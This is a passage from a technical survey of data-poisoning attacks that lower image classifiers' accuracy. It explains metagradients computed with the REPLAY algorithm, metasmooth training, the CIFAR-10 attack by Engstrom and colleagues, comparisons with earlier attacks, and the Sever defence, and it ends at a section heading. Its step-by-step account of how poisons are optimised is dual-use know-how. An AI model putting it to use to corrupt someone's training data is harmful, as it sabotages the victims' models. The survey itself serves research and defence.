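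With at least one recent method, adding the altered images to clean ones gives lower accuracy than training on the clean ones alone. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes perturbations intended to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. Training on the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of 91.16%, and adding the altered half lowered it to 69.68%. The network reached 95.12% on the full clean set, so the total drop was 25.4 points. This required altering half the training set, twenty times the share that Engstrom and colleagues replaced to lower accuracy by 14.4 points.

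## Metagradients: differentiating through the whole training run

None of the attacks on deep networks described so far follows the victim's training from start to finish. In March 2025, Engstrom and colleagues published a way to differentiate exactly through the whole run, using about as much compute as a handful of training runs.

A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's loss with respect to a choice made before training, such as the learning rate or each training image's weight in the loss. For a poisoner, the choice is the pixel values of the poisons. The metagradient is then the two-factor product that makes the bilevel problem hard, and computing it requires no assumption about where training ends.

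### Training as a chain of states

Training is a long sequence of small updates. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, which is everything the optimiser needs in order to continue: the weights and, for most optimisers, some running averages of past gradients. Each state depends only on the one before it and on the data, so

$$s_{t+1} = U_t(s_t, D_p),$$

where $U_t$ stands for one training step on batch number $t$ and $D_p$ are the poisons, as before. After $T$ steps the victim has the final state $s_T$, and the attacker evaluates the validation loss $\ell(s_T)$.

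A small change to a poison alters the result of every step whose batch contains that poison, and the altered state then affects all the later steps. To keep track of both effects, let $a_t$ be the derivative of the final validation loss with respect to the state $s_t$. It gives the change in the final loss if someone nudged the state at step $t$ and then let training carry on as usual. The chain rule gives

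$$\frac{d\ell}{dD_p} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1} \, \frac{\partial U_t}{\partial D_p}, \qquad a_t = a_{t+1} \, \frac{\partial U_t}{\partial s_t}.$$

As in the back-gradient attack, the calculation starts at the end of training, where $a_T$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and works back to the first step, adding one term to the sum each time. At each step, the dot product of $a_{t+1}$ and the updated state is a single number, so software can differentiate it with respect to millions of inputs at once.

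For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the two derivatives are familiar from TGDA, and neither contains a matrix inverse. The derivative with respect to the poisons is $-\eta C_t$, where $C_t$ is the cross-derivative of the loss on that batch. The derivative with respect to the state is $I - \eta H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the same loss.

In a run of 12 epochs, each poison appears in 12 batches, so only 12 terms in the sum are nonzero for its pixels. The other steps still matter because they determine how much of the poison's effect from each batch remains at the end of training.

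The one-dimensional model used earlier for TGDA, with poisons at $x$ making up a share $\lambda$ of the data, shows the sum at work. If every step uses all the data, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,w_t + \eta\lambda x.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the last step contributes $0.1\lambda\,\ell'(w_T)$ to the metagradient, the step before it $0.09\lambda\,\ell'(w_T)$, and the one before that $0.081\lambda\,\ell'(w_T)$. All $T$ terms add up to $(1-0.9^T)\lambda\,\ell'(w_T)$, which matches the exact response given earlier. Early steps count for less here because later training shrinks their effect. In a deep network, an early change can matter more than a late one, because multiplying by $I - \eta H_t$ amplifies small changes where the loss curves downward.

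### Why storing every state is too expensive

The calculation runs backwards, but training produces the states forwards, so the program needs some way of getting at them in reverse order.

Automatic differentiation software normally records the result of every elementary operation. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that doing this for a whole training run would take terabytes, even for a toy model on MNIST. Saving only the states between steps, and redoing the operations inside one step at a time, takes much less space. But a network of 10 million weights, trained with a running average of gradients, has a state of 20 million numbers, or 80 megabytes, so a run of 1,920 steps would fill about 154 gigabytes. That would fit on a disk, but the same number of steps would fill about 23 terabytes for a language model of a billion weights, trained with an optimiser that keeps two running averages.

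Some methods avoid storing training states altogether. Muñoz-González and colleagues ran gradient descent in reverse to recover earlier weights. Engstrom and colleagues decided against this because even simple gradient descent is not reversible in general and rounding errors build up. Differentiation can also run forwards alongside training, but it takes a separate pass for each input value, or about three million passes for a thousand CIFAR-10 poisons.

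### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the rest. This requires training to be deterministic. If the order of the images, the random cropping and every other source of randomness are fixed, restarting from a saved state reproduces exactly the states that originally followed it.

Training for 12 epochs of 160 batches takes 1,920 steps. The program trains the model once and saves 13 states about 148 steps apart. It returns to the last of these and trains to the end again, this time saving 13 states about 11 steps apart. From the last of those, it trains to the end a third time and saves every state. It then works backwards through these final 11 or so steps, deletes their states, and replays the 11 or so steps before them from the previous saved state. Once it has worked back through all 148 steps, it does the same for the 148 before them, and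 so on to the start of training.

The saved states form a tree with 13 branches at every node. Since $13^3 = 2{,}197$ is more than 1,920, three levels are enough. The program stores at most 13 states per level, about 39 in all, or 3 gigabytes for the network above. It executes each step three times to recover the states and a fourth time to differentiate it. In general, a tree with $k$ branches needs storage of order $k \log_k T$ and about $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, and the user chooses $k$:

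| Branches | Levels | States stored | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 22 | 12 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 5 |
| 13 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| 44 | 2 | 88 | 3 |
| 1,920 | 1 | 1,920 | 2 |

The last row is the method that saves every state. (Engstrom and colleagues give 12 epochs in their text but 18 in their list of settings. With 18 epochs, or 2,880 steps, a tree with 15 branches would still need only three levels and 45 stored states.)

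Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented this scheme in *Bergson*, an open-source library, and added a variant whose computing time grows only linearly with the number of steps, while its disk use grows with the square root of that number. This is the same trade-off as in the row with 44 branches, and it makes sense when disk space is cheaper than processor time.

Counting a metagradient as four training runs understates the compute, because the fourth run takes more than the others. An ordinary step already contains a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the training loss, and the program has to differentiate through that pass as well. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as much compute as a single backward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. On that basis, one metagradient takes as much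 compute as five or six ordinary training runs.

Better software may reduce the memory and time this takes. Standard tools don't exploit the structure of a gradient of a gradient. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reorganised such calculations to use less than a tenth of the memory and up to 25% less time.

This computation gives the derivative with respect to every pixel of every poison, however many there are. It also covers the whole validation set, since the attacker needs only the derivative of the average loss. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, studied the harder case of finding a separate metagradient for each of several hundred test images. That normally takes one replay per image, and they looked for combinations of images that give good estimates from fewer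 replays. A poisoner doesn't need separate metagradients, but must recompute the metagradient of the average loss whenever the poisons have changed appreciably.

### Exact but useless gradients

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. This was mostly because, in ordinary training, the effect of a tiny change to the data can grow over thousands of steps, so the final loss rises and falls erratically as the pixels change.

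A simple function shows how an exact derivative can mislead. The function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

never strays more than 0.01 from a straight line of slope 1. Anyone who plotted it at an ordinary scale would see a line going up. But its derivative is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at 47% of all points. Someone who followed the exact derivative would go the wrong way almost half the time.

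Optimisation theory measures this with smoothness. A function is $\beta$-smooth at a point $z$ if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\lVert \nabla f(z) - \nabla f(z') \rVert \le \beta \, \lVert z - z' \rVert \quad \text{for all } z'.$$

If that holds, a gradient descent step of size $1/\beta$ lowers the function by at least $\lVert \nabla f(z) \rVert^2 / 2\beta$. An attacker who wants to raise the loss can step in the opposite direction and is guaranteed at least the same amount of increase. For the wavy line above, $\beta$ is 10,000, so the guarantee holds only for tiny steps, each of which makes almost no progress.

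Nobody can check this condition for a training run, because it would mean trying every possible dataset. Engstrom and colleagues therefore use finite differences. They choose a direction $v$ in which to change the training pixels and a small distance $\delta$, then train three models: one on the original data, one with the pixels moved by $\delta v$, and one with them moved by $2\delta v$. If training responds smoothly, a property they call metasmoothness, the second move should change the model much as the first did. Measuring this doesn't require metagradients, so numerical errors in REPLAY can't distort the result.

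Their practical score looks at the weights rather than at any particular loss. Write $w^{(0)}$, $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$ for the three sets of final weights. For each weight $i$, the score checks whether the two moves pushed it in the same direction, counting $+1$ for agreement and $-1$ for disagreement. It then takes an average over all the weights, in which each one counts in proportion to its overall shift $d_i = |w_i^{(2)} - w_i^{(0)}|$:

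$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sum_i d_i \, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(w_i^{(1)} - w_i^{(0)}\big) \operatorname{sign}\!\big(w_i^{(2)} - w_i^{(1)}\big)}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights. The first goes from 0.50 to 0.53 to 0.55, so both moves are in the same direction and the overall shift is 0.05. The second goes from 0.20 to 0.22 to 0.19, so the moves are in opposite directions and the overall shift is 0.01 in size. The score is $(0.05 - 0.01)/0.06$, or about 0.67.

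A perfectly consistent response scores 1. If the three runs ended at unrelated weights, the score would be close to 0. The middle run would lie between the other two only a third of the time, but the outer two would then be twice as far apart on average as in the other cases, so the weighting would bring the score back to about 0. A score near 0 therefore means that the model's response to one small change is almost no help in predicting its response to the next.

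### Making training metasmooth

To find a procedure with useful metagradients, Engstrom and colleagues varied the training setup of ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured the score for each version. Standard setups did badly. Several changes helped, and the reasons are fairly easy to guess, though the score alone doesn't confirm them:

- **A wider network**, with more channels in each layer. Each weight then has less to do and moves less during training, which makes the whole process closer to linear.
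- **Batch normalisation before the activation function instead of after it.** Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. The activation function bends them, often with a kink at zero, and its inputs are better behaved if the rescaling comes first.
- **Average pooling instead of max pooling.** A network shrinks its internal image by merging neighbouring values. Taking the largest value means that a slight change in one pixel can switch which value passes through, while an average changes gradually.
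- **Scaling down the final outputs** before they become probabilities. This keeps the model from becoming extremely confident, so the gradients change more slowly. (The paper describes the scaling as a factor of ten in the text and lists 0.125, a factor of eight, among the settings.)

Engstrom and colleagues found that output scaling and the position of batch normalisation were crucial. The ResNet-9 that Chen and colleagues used in 2026 has some of the same features. It is 80 channels wide at the first layer and 640 at the last, normalises before every activation, uses average pooling, and has an activation function without a kink.

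The smoother versions were slightly less accurate. Engstrom and colleagues' clean model was about 2.5 points less accurate than the ResNet-18 that Lu and colleagues attacked. Most of that gap may be unrelated to smoothness, since ResNet-18 is deeper and 12 epochs is a short run. Chen and colleagues' models averaged 89.88% after 20 epochs.

The change in training procedure matters more to a poisoner than the loss of accuracy. Someone who uses metagradients to pick a learning rate can train the final model in whatever way makes the metagradients reliable, but an attacker can't choose how the victim trains. If the victim uses max pooling and normalises after the activations, poisons optimised on the metasmooth version have to work on a somewhat different model.

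The score is also limited because it describes only small changes to the original data along one direction. An optimised attack changes the data much more, in a direction that is far from random, and training might respond less smoothly along the way.

### Comparison with the older shortcuts

TGDA's formula turns out to be a special case of the metagradient. Suppose the whole run took place at a single minimum, with the same Hessian $H$ and cross-derivative $C$ at every step. The response of the weights to the poisons would then be

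$$-\eta \left[ I + (I-\eta H) + (I-\eta H)^2 + \dots \right] C.$$

If all the curvatures are positive and the steps are small enough, this geometric series converges to $-H^{-1}C$ as the number of steps grows, which is the formula behind TGDA. In a real run, the Hessian changes between steps and training stops after finitely many of them. The metagradient uses the actual Hessians and number of steps. In a flat direction, where the inverse Hessian does not exist, $T$ terms of the series still add up to a finite number, $\eta T$.

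Short unrolling keeps only a few terms of the sum. Unrolling two steps, for example, covers about a thousandth of a 1,920-step run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyses approximations that also follow the training run but need less compute. It finds that their error depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

Researchers have measured these differences by testing how well each method predicts the effect of leaving images out. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) multiplied each training image's loss by a weight and computed the metagradient with respect to those weights. Its entries predict how the loss on a test image would change if any set of images were left out of training. They then removed random sets of 1% of the images and retrained. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared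 with 0.25 for the best earlier methods.

Quirke and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model they had fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. Metagradients scored 0.983. A method that divides the run into segments and treats the Hessian as constant within each scored 0.387, and one that uses an approximate inverse Hessian at the end of training scored 0.257. The inverse Hessian method takes less computation, but these results suggest that it gives an attacker a poor estimate of what the poisons will do.

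Even an exact metagradient reliably predicts only the effect of small changes to the training data. Chen and colleagues removed either 1% or 5% of the images from CIFAR-10 and retrained ResNet-9 300 times at each rate. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.91 at 1% and 0.78 at 5%. An attacker who alters 2.5% of the images beyond recognition therefore has to make the changes in small steps and keep recomputing the metagradient.

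### Long runs and different seeds

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious doubts so far. In *MathaMAGICal*, they trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic exercises, and computed metagradients for blocks of training text. In a model with 86 million weights, the running derivative (the $a_t$ in the formulas above) grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over the full 30,518 steps, that multiplies it by more than $10^{50}$, far beyond the largest number the usual 32-bit format can hold. As a result, 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score.

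Lee and colleagues then capped the running derivative so that it could not overflow. This made all the scores finite, but they predicted the results of retraining poorly, with a correlation of 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another. These figures are rough because there were only 12 retrained models per seed, but they are far below 0.9. The predictions were good again when Lee and colleagues differentiated through short stretches of training instead.

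| Stretch of training | Steps | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short windows, language model with 152 million weights | 100 | 0.86 to 0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning a language model, 1% removed | 256 | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
| Longer window, language model with 86 million weights | 400 | −0.08 | Lee and colleagues |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from scratch, 1% removed | 2,000 | 0.91 | Chen and colleagues |
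| Full training of the 86-million-weight model, capped | 30,518 | 0.17 to 0.22 | Lee and colleagues |

Training length can't be the whole explanation, since predictions stayed accurate over 2,000 steps for the image classifier but failed after 400 for a language model. Batch size may also matter. In Lee and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, batches of 512 blocks gave correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 and batches of 64 gave 0.08, but the number of steps changed along with the batch size, so the two effects are hard to separate. Smoothing the training was also difficult. Stronger damping in the optimiser, which limits how sharply its updates react to small gradients, produced a model that solved none of the 200 test problems, while the undamped one solved 189.

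These failures probably don't affect CIFAR-10 attacks. A run of 1,920 steps is a sixteenth as long as Lee and colleagues' full run, and growth of 0.5% per step would multiply the derivative by about 14,000, which is easy to store. Chen and colleagues' run was almost the same length. But an attacker poisoning a large model over a long training run could not rely on exact metagradients.

Random seeds are a more immediate problem for a poisoner. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the randomness because they wanted to explain one particular model, but a victim may train with a different seed. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts still had the largest effects each time, both helpful and harmful, but the particular blocks changed.

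If image classifiers behave the same way, much of a single metagradient would be specific to one run, and poisons that follow it too closely would fail on a newly trained model. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with MetaPoison and averaged over 24 networks. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest averaging over seeds to predict how a training procedure behaves in general. An attacker could also draw a new seed for each metagradient, so that the run-specific parts tend to cancel over many poison updates.

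## The CIFAR-10 attack with 1,000 altered images, and how it compares with earlier ones

Engstrom and colleagues used a new seed for each metagradient when they poisoned CIFAR-10. Before each change to the poisons, they trained a new model from random weights on a newly shuffled training set, measured its test accuracy, and then used the same run to compute the next metagradient. Every accuracy figure therefore comes from a model that had not been used to optimise the poisons in its training set.

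The attack targeted the metasmooth ResNet-9. The attacker replaced 1,000 of its 40,000 training images and could change both the pixels and the labels. Choosing which images to replace might do more damage, but Engstrom and colleagues kept the choice fixed for simplicity.

The 1,000 poisons lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. Mistakes on the test set rose by about 1,440, from about 760 to about 2,200. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reaches 83%.

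### How each update works

The poisons start as the 1,000 original images with their correct labels. For each update, the attacker draws a batch of validation images and uses REPLAY to compute the metagradient $g$ of the loss on that batch. The poisons $z$ then change to

$$z \leftarrow \Pi\big(z + \eta \, \operatorname{sign}(g)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any invalid value to the nearest valid one.

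Because the formula uses only the sign of the metagradient, every pixel moves up or down by the same amount. This probably helps, because a few huge metagradient entries could otherwise dominate the update. But a pixel whose metagradient is mostly noise moves as far as one that matters. New seeds reduce this problem over many updates, because random signs partly cancel. After 100 updates, a pixel with the same sign every time has moved 100 steps, while one whose sign is random is typically about ten steps from where it began.

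The projection $\Pi$ enforces the valid-image constraint. If a step of 0.05 takes a pixel from 0.98 to 1.03, the projection sets it back to 1. Nothing else limits how far a pixel may move, so a poison can look nothing like the original image.

The attacker changes the labels in the same way. Each label is a list of ten probabilities that add up to 1. With only three classes, the label "cat" would be (1, 0, 0). A step of 0.1 away from "cat" and towards the other two gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which adds up to 1.1. The nearest valid label is about (0.867, 0.067, 0.067).

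Mixed labels let the attacker do more with each altered image than single-class labels would. The cross-entropy gradient for a mixed label is the weighted average of the gradients for the separate classes. An image labelled "half cat, half ship" therefore has the same effect as two copies, one labelled "cat" and one "ship", each with half the usual weight. CIFAR-10 stores one class per image, so an attacker who can only upload images with ordinary labels could not use mixed ones. Engstrom and colleagues do not report how well the attack works with single-class labels or with the original labels unchanged.

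The victim's training also randomly mirrored some images and shifted images by up to two pixels, so the poisons had to work in slightly different positions. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both published training lengths, 12 and 18 epochs, because the longer one trains the model on each poison 50% more times.

The attack needs a lot of compute for such a small dataset, far more than Gradient Canceling does. At five or six training runs per metagradient, 100 updates would take as much compute as 500 to 600 training runs. The attacker also has to make the updates one after another, because each depends on the poisons from the last.

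### The same poisons in ordinary training

A real victim is unlikely to use metasmooth training, so Engstrom and colleagues also used a corresponding standard procedure to train on data containing the finished poisons. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

That 10.2-point drop is 71% of the drop in the metasmooth model, and still about four times the budget. So the attacker needs metasmooth training to make the poisons, but the victim does not have to use it for them to work.

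This is a fairly easy test of transfer, though, because the two procedures are closely related. Even so, the damage fell by more than a quarter. A victim might use a much deeper network, or a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remark in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that targeted attacks lose much of their strength when the attacker has to build them on a substitute model. The metagradient poisons might too, but nobody has published a test of them on a different architecture.

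### Why Gradient Canceling did so badly in this test

When Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling for comparison, it lowered accuracy by less than one point, compared with 13.73 points in the 2023 experiments by Lu and colleagues. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their valid-image constraint, which Lu and colleagues did not impose.

The MNIST experiment in which Lu and colleagues clipped their poisons tests this explanation. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points before and after clipping and, in brackets, the share of the drop that clipping removed.

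| Model | 3% added | 10% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 → 11.28 (51%) | 63.83 → 26.77 (58%) | 67.01 → 28.99 (57%) |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 → 3.25 (47%) | 9.77 → 5.10 (48%) | 12.05 → 6.53 (46%) |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 → 5.87 (39%) | 20.10 → 12.50 (38%) | 23.80 → 13.32 (44%) |

(The main comparison in the same paper gives 22.97 points instead of 22.79 for logistic regression at 3%. One of them probably has two digits swapped.)

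Clipping clearly reduces the damage, but on MNIST it removed only about half. If it removed the same share on CIFAR-10 at 3%, the drop would shrink from 13.73 points to between 6.8 and 8.4. Clipping would have to remove more than 93% of the damage to bring the drop below one point. The MNIST results therefore support clipping as a partial explanation, accounting for only about half of the gap.

In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) also found that their attack did less damage when the poisons were more tightly limited. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* compares unrestricted poisons with poisons kept within the pixel range of ordinary images and poisons kept within a small neighbourhood of real images. Poisons within the ordinary pixel range still ruined training in most runs. However, the attacker had the big advantage of being able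 to make new poisons at every training step.

#### Why clipping weakens the poisons

One plausible reason is that Gradient Canceling needs poisons with very long gradients, about 33 times as long as the average clean gradient at a budget of 3%. For logistic regression, the gradient on an image is the image itself multiplied by the errors in the predicted probabilities. Those errors are never larger than 1, so the attacker can make the gradient much longer only by using larger pixel values, which clipping prevents.

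This cannot be the full explanation, because the share of the damage that clipping removed hardly changed between budgets of 3% and 100%, and for two of the three models it rose slightly. If nothing else were involved, clipping should matter much less at 100%, where the poison gradient only has to be as long as the clean one.

The timing of the clipping may explain it. Lu and colleagues describe these results as coming from "clipped output", which suggests that they clipped the poisons only after optimising them. That would upset the balance between the gradients at any budget. Their algorithm also allows the attacker to clip after each step, so that later steps can compensate. They mention this projection step when they introduce the results, so it is unclear which method they used. If they clipped only at the end, a more careful attacker would lose less than half the damage, and the constraint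 alone becomes an even less likely explanation for the drop of less than one point on CIFAR-10.

#### What else could explain the gap

Some of the differences between the two CIFAR-10 experiments are too small to matter much. One budget was 2.5% and the other 3%, and replacing images in place of adding them made almost no difference on MNIST. The other differences could be more important:

- **The target parameters.** Engstrom and colleagues say that the target is an inaccurate model close to the clean one, but not how strongly they corrupted it or how they chose it. They also give no step size or number of steps for the attack. A poor choice of any of these could make a strong attack look weak.
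- **The starting weights.** Lu and colleagues retrained from the same random seed for every attack. If the clean model they corrupted came from that seed too, the victim would have started from the same point as the model behind the target, which might have made the target easier to reach. They do not say whether it did. Engstrom and colleagues drew new starting weights for each model in their own attack.
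- **The network and its training.** ResNet-18 trained until it converged, while ResNet-9 had a short run with settings chosen to make metagradients work. Those settings scale down the model's outputs, which changes the gradients that the poisons have to cancel.

Batch normalisation is another possible explanation, though this is only a guess. ResNet-18 rescales the outputs of its layers by their spread over the current batch. With a budget of 3%, a batch of 128 images contains three or four poisons on average. These could dominate the spread and shrink the signals from all the clean images in the batch, by an amount that changes with the number of poisons. This would require pixel values very far outside the normal range, so valid images could not do it nearly as well. As Lu and colleagues describe them, the MNIST models have no batch normalisation, so the valid-image constraint would matter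 less there than on CIFAR-10.

Running Gradient Canceling twice on the same CIFAR-10 network, with and without the constraint and with nothing else changed, would settle most of this. Neither group reports doing so, and Engstrom and colleagues do not report how much damage their own attack does without the constraint.

### The attacks side by side

The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. The figures for ResNet-18 come from the 2022 and 2023 papers by Lu and colleagues, and those for ResNet-9 come from Engstrom and colleagues. The last column gives the accuracy drop divided by the budget in percent. A dash means the setting is unclear.

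| Attack | Budget | Pixel range | Labels | Network | Drop (points) | Drop per percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 3% added | Images unchanged | Wrong, not optimised | ResNet-18 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| MetaPoison, adapted | 3% added | – | Not optimised | ResNet-18 | 2.05 | 0.7 |
| TGDA | 3% added | No explicit limit | Not optimised | ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 1.8 |
| Gradient matching | 3% added | – | Not optimised | ResNet-18 | 6.01 | 2.0 |
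| Gradient Canceling, 2023 | 3% added | Unlimited | Not optimised | ResNet-18 | 13.73 | 4.6 |
| Gradient Canceling, 2025 test | 2.5% replaced | 0 to 1 | – | ResNet-9 | Under 1 | Under 0.4 |
| Metagradient descent | 2.5% replaced | 0 to 1 | Optimised | ResNet-9, metasmooth | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| Same poisons, ordinary training | 2.5% replaced | 0 to 1 | Optimised | ResNet-9, standard | 10.2 | 4.1 |

Engstrom and colleagues write that their method outperforms earlier attacks by an order of magnitude. Chen, one of the co-authors, says the same in *Metagradient Descent* (2025), a graduate thesis on the same work.

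The researchers' own test supports a narrow version of the claim. On one network, with valid images only, metagradient descent lowered accuracy at least 14 times as much as Gradient Canceling did when they ran it. The exact ratio means little, because Gradient Canceling's drop of less than one point is close to the variation expected between training runs.

The metagradient attack's drop of 14.4 points is only 5% larger than the published 2023 result of 13.73, or about 26% larger per percent of budget. Under ordinary training, the metagradient poisons did less damage than Gradient Canceling had done to ResNet-18. If Gradient Canceling with valid images lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.8 to 8.4 points, as the MNIST results would suggest, metagradient descent is about twice as strong.

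None of these comparisons is quite fair. Gradient Canceling allowed unlimited pixel values but kept the correct labels, while metagradient descent allowed any labels but only valid images. The freedom to choose labels might also explain part of the 14-fold difference, if Gradient Canceling's labels were fixed in the 2025 test as they were in 2023.

Engstrom and colleagues compared their attack, metagradient descent, only with Gradient Canceling. If Gradient Canceling depends so heavily on invalid pixels, it may not be the strongest earlier attack when the images have to be valid. The gap between metagradient descent and the best earlier attack would again be two- or threefold if TGDA and gradient matching kept most of their strength with valid images.

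What the evidence does establish is that 1,000 valid images, with labels of the attacker's choosing, can lower a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by nearly six times the budget. No earlier result in the table shows this for images that an attacker could save as ordinary picture files. (Saving them would round each pixel to one of 256 levels, a change of at most 0.002, which is unlikely to matter.)

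### Other recent attacks

There seems to be no published replication of the 2025 experiment, and no later attack on the same task with a fixed set of poisons. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) used Gradient Canceling and called it state of the art, and the January 2026 version kept that wording. Lu and Kamath, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop the attack.

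The attack by Bouaziz and colleagues does more damage, but it assumes a much more powerful attacker, who sees the model's current weights at every training step and adds new poisons to each batch. To make them, the attacker first computes a harmful gradient, such as the average clean gradient with every coordinate shifted by a multiple of that coordinate's usual variation. The attacker then searches for valid images whose gradient is as close to the harmful one as possible.

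With plain gradient descent and poisons making up 1% of each batch, three out of four training runs of a small CIFAR-10 network diverged (their weights grew out of control). With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient, the same attack lowered the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. Increasing the poisons to 20% of each batch lowered it to 62.1%.

An attacker who poisons 1% of each batch and never reuses a poison supplies about half as many poisons as there are clean images over 50 epochs, far more than a 1% budget allows. Engstrom's attacker must choose all 1,000 images before training starts and cannot react to what happens during training. The experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues is closer to a setting where many participants keep sending data to a shared model than to one where someone downloads a finished dataset.

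*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) uses a similar search for images that produce a chosen gradient and tests it on MNIST. Adding 200 such images could leave accuracy ten points lower after five epochs, even though the victim shuffled the data. Longer training might repair some of this damage, and a result on handwritten digits is weak evidence about CIFAR-10.

### Conditions that remain untested

Engstrom and colleagues report the attack at a single budget, 1,000 images. With 100 poisons it might do a tenth of the damage, or most of the 14.4-point drop in accuracy might come from the first few hundred. Gradient Canceling's diminishing returns are weak evidence about how this attack scales, because metagradient descent has no fixed target.

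They also tested the attack on only one dataset. Elsewhere in the paper they computed metagradients for much larger models, with up to two billion weights, to choose good training data. There they adjusted how much each example counted at one late step of training, 325 steps before the end in one case and 150 in another, so the calculation only had to go back that far. A poisoner wants to know an image's effect over the whole run, so these results do not show that the attack would work on a large model.

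Overall accuracy also doesn't show which images are misclassified. In a test of targeted poisoning on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found an average success rate of 79%. The attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of image and wrong class, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them. The 1,440 extra mistakes in the metagradient experiment may be just as unevenly distributed. If most of them fall in two or three classes, the victim would be much more likely to notice a problem with the training data.

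Engstrom and colleagues published pictures of some of the poisons with their labels, but did not test whether a person looking through the training set, or a program that searches for unusual images, would notice them.

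## What defences have been shown to do

Nearly all the accuracy drops so far come from victims who trained on all the data they had collected. A more careful victim could remove suspicious images before training, limit how much any one image can affect the result, or ignore unusual gradients during training. Researchers have tried all three against accuracy-degrading attacks, mostly on small problems such as MNIST. Nobody seems to have published a test of any defence against the metagradient poisons of Engstrom and colleagues.

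### Sever: removing points whose gradients stand out

Sever, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and others published in 2019, looks for training points that pull the weights in an unusual direction. The victim trains a model on all the data, computes the gradient of the loss for each training image, and subtracts the average gradient from each. The victim then finds the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most. An image's score is the squared length of its vector along that direction. The victim removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

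Suppose a model has two weights and 100 training images, three of which are poisons. For each weight, the clean gradients scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the poisons' gradients have length 10 and all point along the first weight, the variance along that weight is about four times the variance along the second. Each poison then scores about 94 and a typical clean image about 1, so Sever catches all three poisons. But if the poisons' gradients have length 1.5, about 14 of the 97 clean images score higher than the poisons.

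Sever should work well against Gradient Canceling, because at small budgets the average gradient of the poisons must be much longer than that of the clean images. The poisons stand out less than this suggests, because the gradients of clean images partly cancel when averaged, so a single clean image usually has a much longer gradient than the average. Lu and colleagues tested Sever on MNIST along with two other defences. One removes the points with the largest estimated influence on the model. The other, MaxUp, makes several randomly perturbed copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points with 3% poisons added.

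| Model and poisons | No defence | Influence | Sever | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 21.99 | 12.81 | 22.59 |
| Logistic regression, clipped poisons | 11.28 | 11.17 | 9.66 | 11.26 |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 | 5.59 | 3.22 | 6.08 |
| Three-layer network, clipped poisons | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.26 | 3.24 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 8.57 | 5.55 | 9.39 |
| Convolutional network, clipped poisons | 5.87 | 5.56 | 4.36 | 5.83 |

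Sever cut the convolutional network's drop in test accuracy from 9.55 to 5.55 points, while the other two defences made little difference. Sever probably missed many of the poisons. Damage to this network is roughly proportional to the budget when the budget is small (a 0.8% budget lowered accuracy by 2.77 points), so a remaining drop of 5.55 points is about what we would expect if more than half of the poisons had stayed in the training set.

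Sever undid 42% of the damage that the original poisons did to the convolutional network, but only 26% of the damage from poisons clipped to valid images, perhaps because clipping shortens the gradients that Sever uses to detect poisons. The remaining drop of 4.36 points exceeds the budget.

Sever helped less at larger budgets. It reduced the convolutional network's accuracy drop from 20.10 to 16.55 points with 10% poisons, and from 23.80 to 21.05 with 100%, where poisons make up half the data. At that level, the poisons no longer need unusually long gradients, and they shift the average from which Sever measures.

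In this test, the victim removed as many points as the attacker had added, a number a real victim wouldn't know. The attacker also made no attempt to evade Sever, although Koh and colleagues had already shown, for simpler models, that attackers who plan for a filter can often get past it.

### Deep Partition Aggregation: many models and a vote

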